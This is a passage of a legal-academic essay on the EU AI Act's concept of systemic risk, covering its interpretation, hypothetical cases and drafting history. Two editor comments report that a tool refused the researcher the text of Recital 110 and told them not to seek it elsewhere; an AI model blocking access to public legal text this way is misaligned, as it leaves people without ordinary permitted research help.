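The risk must also have a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues describe two readings of this phrase. On a commercial reading, the impact has to be economic, such as lost production or higher prices. On a rights reading, the Union market includes the laws that structure it, such as fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights is also an impact on the market.

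The commercial reading has some support. The Act builds on product safety law, and its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market. The legislators also chose the word "market". But the commercial reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the sentence, which mentions negative effects on fundamental rights and on society. A model that helped a government identify anonymous critics would cause grave harm to rights even if retail sales did not fall.

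For this reason among others, Hacker and colleagues favour the rights reading. They point out that the Act lists the protection of fundamental rights among its aims and regulates non-commercial activities such as policing and border control. They also draw on a long scholarly tradition, going back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, of seeing markets as creations of law. On this view, a right not to suffer discrimination helps define the Union market.

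Hacker and colleagues admit that the wording isn't conclusive. The definition refers to an impact on the market "due to" negative effects on rights, which suggests that the market impact is a separate result of those effects. If every serious violation of rights were automatically a market impact, the legislators could have left the market out of the definition. Hacker and colleagues recommend leaving it out in a future revision.

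*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the AI Act with the DSA. The DSA refers to systemic risks "in the Union" and doesn't mention the market. But Article 114 is a legal basis for both laws, so Palumbo suggests that the different wording may have little effect on which risks they cover. Large risks to society also affect the internal market indirectly.

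This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on a theory of what markets are. An attack on hospitals or a corrupted election would have economic consequences, and a provider would struggle to show that those consequences were insignificant. The condition still excludes some risks, though. If a model helped to rig an election on another continent, with no noticeable effect in the EU, the risk would not be systemic under Article 3(65), even if the damage to democracy were enormous. The word "Union" may therefore limit the definition more than "market" does.

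### Reach or negative effects

The impact on the market can arise in either of two ways. The first is through the models' reach, meaning how widely people and businesses in the EU use them. For example, if thousands of companies use the same model to prepare invoices and an update makes it miscalculate sales tax, the combined cost could be large even though nobody's health or safety is at stake.

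The definition of systemic risk begins with "a risk", which Article 3(2) defines in terms of harm. Reach alone is not a risk, since a popular model that works well affects the market without harming anyone. A provider assessing the impact of a model's reach therefore has to identify a harm and consider its probability and severity.

The impact can instead be due to negative effects on one of the listed interests, in which case the model need not be popular. Palumbo observes that, because the Act refers to high-impact capabilities and computing power, a provider with few customers can also create systemic risk. By contrast, the DSA's rules on systemic risk apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

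The list of interests ends with "the society as a whole", a phrase that Palumbo argues is broad enough to make the list open in practice. The list still looks closed on paper, since the definition doesn't include "such as" or "among others". Mass unemployment or a general loss of trust in written evidence could fit under the phrase. The legislators may have wanted this flexibility for a technology whose effects they couldn't predict. Because the list excludes very little, a provider who wants to show that a risk isn't systemic will usually do better to argue about specificity.

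The word "foreseeable" excludes effects that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, since a provider can't assess them. But once researchers have published evidence that models can cause a certain harm, a provider can hardly call it unforeseeable, even if its own model has never caused it.

### Spread along the value chain

Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. This usually happens because many products depend on one model. If a model has learned to associate nursing with women, that association can pass into a recruitment program, a careers website and a tool for writing job advertisements, even though a different company built each one. Each company may test only its own product and assume the problem is limited to it.

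Hacker and colleagues describe this as vertical spread, from a model into the services built on it. The DSA deals more with horizontal spread, as when a false story passes from one user to another on a social network. The two can combine if a model supplies a false story to a platform's search tool and users then share it.

The definition requires only that a risk "can" spread, so a risk can meet this condition before it has spread. The definition also doesn't specify how many products or users amount to "at scale". If a company uses its own model in a single product, the value chain consists of only the company and its users, but the risk can still reach many people if the product has 100 million users. The condition would exclude a fault in one customer's installation that can't pass to anyone else.

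### A model that helps to make a biological weapon

In a hypothetical case, one of the most advanced general-purpose models can guide someone with little training through producing a dangerous pathogen. It goes beyond textbook material by finding the mistakes in a failed experiment and suggesting corrections.

The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities under the level reading, provided less advanced models give much less help. It is probably not specific to them under the category reading, because an older model that explains basic laboratory methods also helps slightly. If the developer has trained its model to refuse such requests, the risk is still systemic under Hacker and colleagues' argument, because refusals are a form of mitigation.

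An epidemic would easily meet the Union market condition. It would damage public health and security, and it would also close businesses and disrupt trade, which satisfies even the commercial reading. The model's reach hardly matters, because one person could be enough to cause an epidemic even if the model had only a few hundred users.

The value chain is a less natural fit. A pathogen spreads from person to person, not through the chain of companies between a model's developer and its users. Access to the dangerous capability can spread through that chain, however. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on the model may pass the capability on to its customers, possibly with weaker safeguards. In this sense, the risk can spread at scale even if the attack happens only once.

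So the risk meets every condition, and Hacker and colleagues agree that risks of this type typically do. Article 3(65) sets no minimum probability, so the risk qualifies even if its probability is very low. A narrow model that can only design proteins might give an expert more dangerous help than any chatbot, but its risk can't be systemic under the Act because it isn't a general-purpose model.

The classification could also change over time. Suppose that in three years small, cheap models give the same help as the most advanced ones. The public would be in more danger than before, because more people could get that help. Yet on the level reading, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, unless those had become more dangerous still. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that the definition covers what worried its drafters.

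### A model that ranks job applicants unfairly

Suppose recruitment programs from many companies use the same advanced model, which tends to rank applicants over fifty below equally qualified younger ones. Three of the conditions are fairly easy to meet. Discrimination is a negative effect on fundamental rights. It affects the Union market on the rights reading and, as Hacker and colleagues argue, on the commercial reading, because employers who reject the best candidates for the wrong reasons lose productivity. The bias can also spread along the value chain into every program built on the model, so applying to other employers may not help an applicant whom the model marks down.

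Specificity is the difficult condition, because the research reviewed by Hacker and colleagues on how bias changes with model size is mixed. Larger models with suitable training can show less explicit bias, such as openly stating that older people are worse workers. But implicit bias, which appears in the associations a model makes, increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. Another large study found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that greater size did not guarantee fairness.

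Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. They argue that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more harm. The Code of Practice also mentions discrimination among the matters providers must consider.

Whether a more advanced model poses a higher risk can depend on whether the risk is measured per applicant or per year. Suppose that an older model wrongly marks down 6 percent of the applicants over fifty whom it ranks, and an advanced model only 4 percent. If the older model ranks 1 million such applicants a year and the advanced one ranks 10 million, the older model harms 60,000 people and the advanced model 400,000. The advanced model's risk is then a third lower per applicant but more than six times higher per year. Article 3(2) leaves open which unit to use, so the level reading of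 "specific" does too.

The yearly figure supports Hacker and colleagues' view, but the whole increase comes from wider use. Article 3(65) already includes reach as one way a risk can affect the market. If reach is also enough to show that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, any fault in a popular advanced model could qualify as a systemic risk. Hallucinations would then qualify as easily as discrimination, although Hacker and colleagues are much more doubtful about hallucinations.

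A better argument would link the model's wide use to its capabilities. Employers might let an advanced model interview candidates and reject them without human review, which they would never have let an older model do. The harm would then depend on what the model can do as well as how many people use it. Recital 110 supports this argument a little, because it names both reach and fairness among the factors that affect systemic risk. But a provider whose model was no more biased than its predecessors, and did the same job, would have a good case that the risk is ordinary.

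The applicants would still have some protection, because the maker of each recruitment program must deal with the bias under Article 9 once the high-risk rules apply, whether or not the risk is also systemic. But the model's developer would have no duty to correct the fault at its source.

### The definitions and their legal consequences

Neither definition imposes a duty by itself. Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act identifies high-risk systems by their function or sector, but classifies general-purpose models as either presenting systemic risk or not. The extra duties apply to models classified as presenting systemic risk. A provider can't avoid all of these duties by showing that one risk, such as biased ranking, doesn't meet the definition of systemic risk, but the definition helps determine which risks the provider must assess.

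| | Risk, Article 3(2) | Systemic risk, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Any harm, in practice mainly harm from high-risk AI systems | Harm from the most advanced general-purpose AI models |
| Source of harm | Any source | The models' high-impact capabilities |
| Scale | No minimum; harm to one person is enough | Significant impact on the Union market and the ability to spread at scale across the value chain |
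| Legal consequence | Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks under Article 9 | Providers of models classified under Article 51 must assess and mitigate the risks under Article 55 |

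## Where the concept of systemic risk came from

<!-- Note for the editor: the comparison below uses the negotiating draft of 6 December 2023, not the final Recital 110. A tool refused the researcher the final recital and said not to look for it elsewhere, so its wording is unchecked here. The US executive order of October 2023 is left out because no page gave its compute figure. The July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, the financial definitions and the 2010 regulation are quoted second-hand. -->

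The Act's general definition of risk came from international standards, and its wording practically matches that of ISO/IEC Guide 51. The concept of systemic risk came from international standards only in a loose sense. In December 2023, negotiators drafted a list of example risks, copying it partly word for word from texts that governments had agreed a few weeks earlier. The definition of systemic risk draws mostly on EU law and the negotiators' own earlier drafts, and there is no sign that anyone used ISO's work on the subject.

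Similar ideas are weak evidence of borrowing, because people in many fields worry about harm that spreads. Shared wording is better evidence, especially if it includes a mistake that two writers are unlikely to make independently.

### A term from banking

The term "systemic risk" was first used about banks and financial markets. Hacker and colleagues trace its prominence to the years after the Great Depression, and its formal definition to financial research in the 1980s and 1990s. In one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott wrote of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components".

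Suppose bank A fails while it owes 50 million euros to bank B, and B has only 40 million euros of capital to absorb losses. B then fails too and stops repaying bank C. Depositors at other banks panic and withdraw their savings, which endangers even banks that never lent to A. Systemic risk is the risk that one bank's failure will cause others to fail in this way, as distinct from the ordinary risk that a bank's shareholders will lose their money.

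EU legislators had used the concept for 25 years before they applied it to AI. A 1998 directive aimed to reduce systemic risk in the settlement of payments and securities trades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the financial system as a whole. The 2010 regulation on the Board uses the term for possible disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the wider economy.

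The AI Act also refers to the market, but it doesn't name a system that has to be at risk. A risk can meet Article 3(65) if its effects are significant and can spread, even if it doesn't threaten to make anything break down. Hacker and colleagues object that a definition based on the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research in finance, which concentrates on how institutions affect one another. This is a good objection to the name but a weaker one to the rule, because legislators may have sound reasons to regulate the most capable models even if "systemic" is the wrong word.

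### Risks to vital systems

The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) applied the term far outside finance. The report deals with risks to "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. It covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety.

The report contrasts systemic risks with car accidents, which harm individuals but have only an isolated effect on society. A risk is systemic in this sense if its harm spreads and damages something that everyone relies on. The number of victims isn't the test, since car accidents kill a great many people in total. For example, a computer virus that stops the trains may also keep nurses from reaching their hospitals, while a fatal car crash leaves the transport system working as before.

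The OECD also expected technology to make such risks worse. Networks help people share information and organise aid, but they also give failures more ways to spread. The report's example is the "millennium bug", which arose from an apparently harmless choice about how computers display dates and caused alarm many years later. This is similar to the Act's idea that a fault in one model can pass into many products.

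Still, this is only a resemblance. The European Commission takes part in the OECD's work, so its officials could easily have known the report, but the Act's definition shares no distinctive wording with it. The definition also makes an impact on the Union market a condition, whereas the OECD deliberately left out systemic risks to markets.

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) later wrote guidelines on managing systemic risks, and it too left out purely financial ones. The guidelines cover "socio-technical" systems, such as an electricity grid and the people who run it, and "socio-ecological" systems, such as a fishery and the towns that live from it. According to Hacker and colleagues, the IRGC recommends preparing for shocks, adapting step by step and helping systems to organise themselves.

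That advice suits risks that no single organisation controls, but under the AI Act one company has to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its own model. Applying the Act may require the IRGC's approach where several companies' models interact, but the Act's drafters don't seem to have started from it.

### The ISO specification

If the Act had taken its concept of systemic risk from a technical standard, the obvious source would be ISO/TS 31050, ISO's *Risk management* (2023). ISO published it in October 2023, when the negotiations on the Act were nearly over. It gives organisations guidance on emerging risks, meaning those for which they lack data and experience. It lists systemic risks as one kind, alongside risks that are new to the organisation, familiar risks in an unfamiliar setting, risks that are changing significantly, and new combinations of risks.

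The list doesn't explain what makes a risk systemic, and neither do the specification's own definitions, which cover terms such as "knowledge", "radical innovation" and "organizational resilience". For systemic risks, the specification refers readers to a one-page annex, which is informative and so contains no requirements. In a draft of the specification, ISO (2023) put "the systemic nature of certain risks" under the heading of complexity, next to highly interconnected systems and unknown dependencies.

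Pirani's *Strategies for handling emerging risks in line with ISO 31050*, a vendor's guide, paraphrases ISO's concept of systemic risk as risks that may threaten fundamental societal systems, such as infrastructure, health services and telecommunications. The OECD's 2003 list also included health and telecommunications. If the paraphrase is accurate, ISO's concept came from the OECD's or shares a source with it, and neither concept includes the AI Act's conditions about advanced models and the Union market.

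The ISO specification also has a different purpose. It complements ISO 31000 and deals mainly with consequences for the organisation and its objectives. A hospital could use it to prepare for a failure of the electricity grid, which the hospital didn't cause and can't prevent. The AI Act puts its duty on the company whose model may cause the harm. Both ISO/TS 31050 and the Act use the term "systemic risk", but the term was already in EU law.

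### The Digital Services Act

The EU's closest precedent was the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't define the term. It lists four categories instead:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- risks to civic discourse and elections
- harm to minors and to public well-being

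According to Hacker and colleagues, critics of the DSA accept that an open list is flexible, but complain that it lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what "systemic risk" means. The drafters of the AI Act defined the term, but their definition has its own ambiguities.

*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, by Palumbo, treats the DSA and the AI Act as examples of a single approach that differs from other risk-based regulation in the EU. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that their structure is similar. The DSA has basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the very large, and the AI Act has basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The paper also traces a feature of the AI Act to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant technology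 companies. Under both of these acts, a company that meets the criteria for a classification can still argue that it should not apply.

Some of the wording is also similar. The DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" effects on matters such as democratic processes, and Article 3(65) of the AI Act refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Fundamental rights and public health appear in both laws.

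The DSA may also help explain why the AI Act mentions both reach and negative effects. In 2023 the Commission published a study that applied the DSA's rules to Russian disinformation. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the researchers combined how dangerous the content was in its context with how large its audience was or how intensely that audience was exposed. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to be systemic. On this approach, a false order to evacuate a city could be systemic with a few thousand readers, while a misleading claim about food prices might need millions.

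The largest platforms had to submit their first assessments of systemic risk by the end of August 2023, just over three months before the AI Act deal. Commission officials were therefore working with the concept during the last stage of the negotiations on general-purpose models.

### How the definition changed in the last weeks

In the middle of November 2023, the negotiators were still discussing stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise with codes of practice for models "with systemic risks". A definition appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 28 November in which the Spanish presidency asked the member states for a negotiating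 mandate. By 6 December a leaked draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), had a very different definition, which the final Act changed again.

| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Systemic risk at Union level | Systemic risk at Union level | Systemic risk |
| Origin of the risk | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | The same | The same |
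| Effect on the market | Possible serious harm to "products, capital and services" | Significant impact on the internal market due to reach | Significant impact on the Union market due to reach or negative effects |
| Other effects | Harm to society as a whole, including national security, public policy and public health | Negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, required in addition to reach | The same effects, as an alternative to reach |
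| Spread | Not mentioned | At scale across the value chain | The same |

The November definition looks like an adaptation of the definition in the 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board. The older text refers to a risk "with the potential to have serious negative consequences", and the Council note to one "with the potential to cause serious negative impact". The rest of the November text also resembles EU law. Goods, services and capital are among the things that EU law lets move freely between member states, and public policy and public health are among the traditional grounds for restricting that movement. This doesn't prove that the drafters worked from the 2010 regulation, but its wording is closer to the November text than that of any international text.

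By 6 December, this wording had been replaced by the phrase about a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which came from the rule for classifying models in the November note. Under that rule, a model could fall into the stricter category if the model itself had a significant impact on the internal market due to its own reach. The note presumed such an impact once the model was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The December draft removed this criterion from the classification rule and put the phrase in the definition of systemic risk.

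The most likely explanation is that the negotiators moved the phrase, which would explain the awkward grammar of Article 3(65). The phrase made sense when its subject was a model, because a model can have reach. Once the subject was a risk, "its reach" no longer fitted, and the final text has "their reach" instead.

The origin of the phrase "impact on the Union market" also bears on the choice between its commercial and rights readings. The phrase originally measured how widely businesses used a model, which fits neither reading, because a provider could meet that measure without causing any loss or violating any right. In the final text, the impact can also come from negative effects, but the phrase's history weakens the case for requiring proof of economic damage.

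The final Act also changed "and" to "or". Under the December draft, a systemic risk needed both an impact due to reach and negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. A leading model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not have counted if it had only a few hundred users. Under the final Act, either criterion is enough. This greatly broadened the concept and brought the Act closer to the approach of the disinformation study, in which a very grave danger can be systemic even if its audience is small.

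The condition about the value chain also seems to come from the negotiations. The November note doesn't include it in the definition, but a separate article on codes of practice mentions that systemic risks may "emerge and materialize along the AI value chain". The term "value chain" had a practical meaning for the negotiators, who disagreed about how to divide duties between model developers and the companies that build on their models. Financial writers also describe losses that pass along a chain of institutions, but the negotiations seem enough to explain the condition.

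### The list from the G7

The international texts had much more influence on the examples. The December draft contains an early version of Recital 110, which lists risks that it says "international approaches" have identified as needing attention.

Most of the list comes from the G7's code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI systems, which the Commission published on 30 October 2023 as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies, and the EU takes part in its meetings. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) reports that the G7's digital ministers endorsed the wider policy package on 1 December, five days before the date of the draft recital.

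The code contains eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the first, they should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, and pay attention to seven kinds of risk when testing their systems. Five of these already appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the US government in July. In it, the US administration also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

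| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Draft recital, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | Identical to the G7 |
| Cyberattacks | Systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Systems can "enable" the same three things | The same three things "can be enabled" |
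| Tool use | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Identical to the G7 |
| Self-replication | Models could "make copies of themselves" | Adds "or training other models" | Identical to the G7 |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | Models "can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination" | Identical to the G7 |
| Disinformation | Not in this list | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Identical to the G7 |
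| Chain reactions | Not in this list | Effects on "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Identical to the G7 |

The entry on weapons shows most clearly where the draft recital came from. The American text has a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The G7 text omits the comma, leaving the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and the draft recital has the same mistake. The drafters must therefore have copied the G7 text, or something copied from it, rather than the American commitments. The EU draft also repeats the G7 code's odd expression "an entire domain activity".

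The draft doesn't name the code. It contains the ungrammatical phrase "international approaches such have so far identified", possibly because someone deleted a list of names after "such as". The draft mentions "international approaches" again in its rules on codes of practice, and for that passage *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the Hiroshima code as an example.

The negotiators dropped some of the G7's list, including its reminder that offensive cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence and its reference to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, who might build weapons. They also cut violations of the law, including data protection law, from the entry on bias. In the entry on disinformation, they kept the words but reversed their order, so that threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation, became disinformation "with threats to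 democratic values and human rights".

A less visible but more important change was to the list's purpose. The G7 wrote it as a guide to testing. Under the code, organisations should then address "these risks, in particular systemic risks", which implies that only some of the listed risks are systemic, but the code doesn't explain which. In the draft recital, the whole list appears in a passage that clarifies the meaning of systemic risk. Risks that the G7 had considered worth testing for became examples of systemic risk, with no separate argument for each.

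This may be why some examples fit the Act's definition so poorly. The draft recital mentions bias "with risks to individuals, communities or societies", but most people would call a risk to individuals an ordinary risk. The entry on chain reactions, by contrast, describes the kind of event that finance researchers had in mind. It is one of two entries missing from the American list, so someone added it between July and October.

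The other half of the draft recital draws more on the DSA. Its examples include negative effects on democratic processes and the dissemination of "illegal, false, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful content". It also mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, which would fit easily into the OECD's 2003 report. The recital then describes what increases systemic risk. This passage is very similar to the one Khutsishvili quotes from the final Recital 110, so at least that part of the draft was kept.

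### Why the G7 code is not a technical standard

The code describes itself as "voluntary guidance". The G7 (2023) leaders welcomed it in a joint statement and promised to review and update it. No standards body drafted it or put it to a vote, and an AI company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It also lets governments implement the actions in their own ways.

The code treats technical standards as separate from itself. Its tenth action encourages organisations to help develop "international technical standards" and to use them where appropriate, including for watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

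A technical standard normally describes how to do something, such as run a test or keep a record, in enough detail for an auditor to check. The G7 code contained a list of concerns that negotiators could borrow, but no methods of this kind. For example, companies should devote attention to self-replication "as appropriate", but the code doesn't specify a test or a result that would count as safe.

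### The Bletchley Declaration and the most advanced models

The first risk on the draft recital's list, which is not in the G7 code, concerns "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This means that people may use a model to do harm, or that the model may do things its developers and users don't want and can't easily stop. The same phrase appears word for word in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed at a summit in the United Kingdom on 1 and 2 November 2023. Like the G7 code, the declaration is a political text and not a technical standard.

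The declaration also gives reason to doubt that the EU invented the link between systemic risk and the most advanced models. It refers to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) of the AI Act also uses the words "match or exceed the capabilities" and makes the same comparison with the most advanced models. The UK government, which hosted the summit, had already used almost the same wording in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which acknowledged that it built on existing definitions. The EU wording is in the Council's note of 28 November, less than four weeks after the summit.

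The American commitments of July had a similar limit. They applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. By the time the EU drafted its definition, governments on both sides of the Atlantic were treating the most advanced models as a separate category.

The Bletchley Declaration and the EU's November note also give similar reasons for concern. According to the declaration, people don't fully understand the capabilities of frontier models, which makes the risks hard to predict. The November note describes a model with systemic risk as one whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when it is developed and released. The December draft omits that explanation, so the final law includes a comparison between models but doesn't explain the reason for it.

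The EU changed the British formula in two ways. It limited the concept of systemic risk to general-purpose models, whereas the declaration also covers narrow AI that could cause harm, if its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models. It also left out the word "today's", which would have been ambiguous in a law that stays in force for years.

The larger difference is in how the EU used the formula. At Bletchley, governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, and that frontier systems may "amplify" others, such as disinformation. They didn't claim that a risk must be specific to the frontier to deserve attention. The EU turned an observation about where risks are likely to be highest into a condition that a risk has to meet, and that condition seems to be its own. The word "amplify" also fits the level reading of "specific", on which the most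 advanced models may pose more of a risk that already exists. However, a political declaration carries little weight in interpreting an EU regulation.

### Computing power as a test

The December draft presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Act still does. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, about twelve days to reach 10²⁵.

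The idea of such a threshold came from research on AI policy. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a widely discussed paper of July 2023. The paper suggested a simple rule that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation "has the potential to show sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Its example was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the Act.

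The Council's November note also proposed 10²⁶. The match suggests a connection, though powers of ten are such natural choices that two groups could easily pick the same one. The negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range. They had settled on 10²⁵ by 7 December, when Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the provisional agreement. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ meant that the rule would cover more models. On the imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips, a model would reach the threshold after about twelve days of training instead of about 116.

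The drafts contain no scientific argument for the lower figure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the July paper's "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" are the same as the Act's "high-impact capabilities". The July paper proposed computation as a sign of danger, whereas the Act uses it as a sign that a model is among the most advanced. A model can be very advanced without being very dangerous, so this change makes the threshold less informative about risk, though easier to defend as a measurement.

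### What is known about the drafting

The documents show which institutions drafted the rules more clearly than why they chose the concept of systemic risk. The heading of the December draft refers to an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", which confirms that the Commission supplied at least part of the text. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes a deal that the Commission guided, with proposals from the Spanish presidency. The deal combined the substance of Parliament's position with the structure of the Council's, and added elements of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act.

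In its note to the member states, the Spanish presidency said that the compromise merged the positions of the Council and Parliament and used computation and the number of business users to identify models with systemic risk. The presidency did not explain why it called the risk "systemic" or cite a source for the term. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that time pressure, the public debate about existential risk and the similarity to the DSA probably all contributed. This is an outside analyst's informed guess, written about a month after the deal, but it fits the drafts, which changed substantially within eight days.

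The evidence for the separate parts of the concept varies in strength:

| Part of the concept | Most likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The term "systemic risk" | EU financial law and the DSA | Earlier use in both; the G7 code also uses the term, without defining it |
| Comparison with the most advanced models | British definition of frontier AI | Nearly identical wording |
| Requirement that the risk be specific to those models | The EU's own | No counterpart in the international texts |
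| Impact on the Union market | The EU's own rule for classifying models | Same phrase in the Council note of November |
| Negative effects on rights, health and society | The DSA | Similar wording and similar interests |
| Spread across the value chain | The EU's own negotiations | Similar phrase elsewhere in the November note |
| List of risks in the draft recital | The G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration | Identical phrases, including a shared mistake |
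| Threshold for computation | Research on AI policy | Same method, and at first the same figure |

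## Does every risk have systemic traits?

<!-- Note for the editor: Uuk and colleagues quote Recital 110 in full. This section does not use that text, because a tool had refused the researcher the recital and said not to look for it elsewhere. -->

The AI Act treats systemic risk as a separate category with its own definition and its own duties. One objection is that the category has no natural boundary, because every risk is systemic to some degree. The argument has four steps:

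1. A risk is systemic because it has certain traits, such as complexity and a tendency to spread.
2. Each trait comes in degrees.
3. Practically every real risk has some of each trait.
4. "Systemic" therefore describes a degree and not a kind, and anyone who separates systemic from ordinary risks has to choose where to draw the line.

Carey lists four such traits, drawing on work by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn and others. A systemic risk is complex, meaning many causes interact and are hard to identify and measure. It is uncertain, so nobody can predict precisely when harm will occur or how far it will go. It is ambiguous, because experts can interpret the same findings differently. It also has ripple effects in parts of society far from its source.

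The risk from a program that reads X-rays in a single hospital has all four traits, even though it seems ordinary. A missed tumour may be due to the program, the scanner or a tired radiologist who trusted the program too much. The hospital can't know in advance how well the program will work with a new scanner. Two experts can look at the same error rate and disagree about whether it is acceptable. If a patient falls seriously ill, a family may lose an income and an employer may lose a skilled worker. On this argument, the risk from a model that helps people make biological weapons differs only in having far more of each trait.

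Neither Renn nor Carey states all four steps. Renn's work supplies the traits and some evidence that they have no natural threshold, but Renn still thinks systemic risks need separate treatment. Carey comes closest to making the argument about AI, but doesn't claim that every risk is systemic to some degree.

### Definitions that fit a lit match

In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) examine two well-known definitions and find that neither separates systemic risks from other risks. The OECD's 2003 report describes a systemic risk as one that affects the systems on which society depends. Renn and colleagues ask how large the impact must be, how many people make up a society, and how much they must depend on the system. The OECD didn't answer these questions, and Renn and colleagues see no plausible way to answer them.

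Kaufman and Scott, writing about finance, define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. Renn and colleagues point out that this definition also fits the death of an animal, the bankruptcy of one firm and even the lighting of a match, since in each case a whole system breaks down along with most of its parts. But financial researchers had wanted the concept to distinguish the bankruptcy of one bank from a collapse of the financial system.

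Their list of properties differs a little from Carey's. They describe systemic risks as global, highly interconnected, non-linear and partly random, so that more than one future is possible. "Non-linear" means that a small change can have a disproportionate effect, often at a tipping point that nobody knows in advance. A system either has a tipping point or doesn't, but having one doesn't set systemic risks apart, because even a match has one, at the temperature where it ignites. Of the listed properties, only being global clearly excludes the match, and it would also exclude a disaster confined to one country.

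Renn and colleagues nevertheless keep the distinction for a practical reason. Conventional risks are those for which people can reasonably estimate damage and probability, and then take specific measures. Insurance and safety rules have worked well against these risks. In Germany, fatal accidents at work fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. The same methods have done much less against financial crises, pandemics and climate change.

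They propose that researchers compare new cases with clear examples, such as the 2008 financial crisis, instead of using a threshold. This is reasonable for research, where doubtful cases can remain unresolved, but less useful to a company that has to know before a launch which risks the law requires it to assess.

### Carey's charge of arbitrariness

Carey argues that the split between systemic and non-systemic risk "introduces arbitrariness" into the AI Act. The argument relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that risks depend on decisions. Luhmann calls a possible loss a risk for those whose decision may cause it and a danger for those who merely suffer from it. For example, a developer that releases a powerful model takes a risk, while people who have never used the model face a danger. Choosing which risks to consider and which to ignore is itself a decision, so on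 this view classifying a risk as systemic always involves a decision.

Carey also borrows Luhmann's idea of an empty formula, a legal phrase that gives the impression of action but leaves every real decision open. In Carey's view, the Act's thresholds are empty formulas because they leave unclear what systemic risk is and which harms the law is meant to prevent. A model below the computation threshold could endanger many people if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a model above it might pose no systemic risk.

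This is good evidence that the Act may misclassify models, but it doesn't show that the distinction between risks is arbitrary. A fire inspector who examines only buildings over 20 metres tall will miss some dangerous low ones, but can still have a sound definition of fire risk. "Empty" is also too strong for the definition in Article 3(65), which excludes every risk from narrow models and every risk that can't spread along the value chain.

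Carey is more convincing on who decides. If the law doesn't set the boundary, developers have to, and Carey expects them to prefer risks they can measure with technical tests. A developer can count how often a model gives dangerous chemical instructions but has no comparable test for a gradual loss of trust in elections, so the loss of trust could receive less attention regardless of its importance.

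### Four dimensions and thirteen categories

Hacker and colleagues try to give the concept more content. From definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they derive four dimensions of systemic risk:

- the scale and scope of the harm
- collective harm, which goes beyond the sum of harms to individuals
- harm that may be irreversible
- complexity, which lets failures spread in ways that nobody can fully predict

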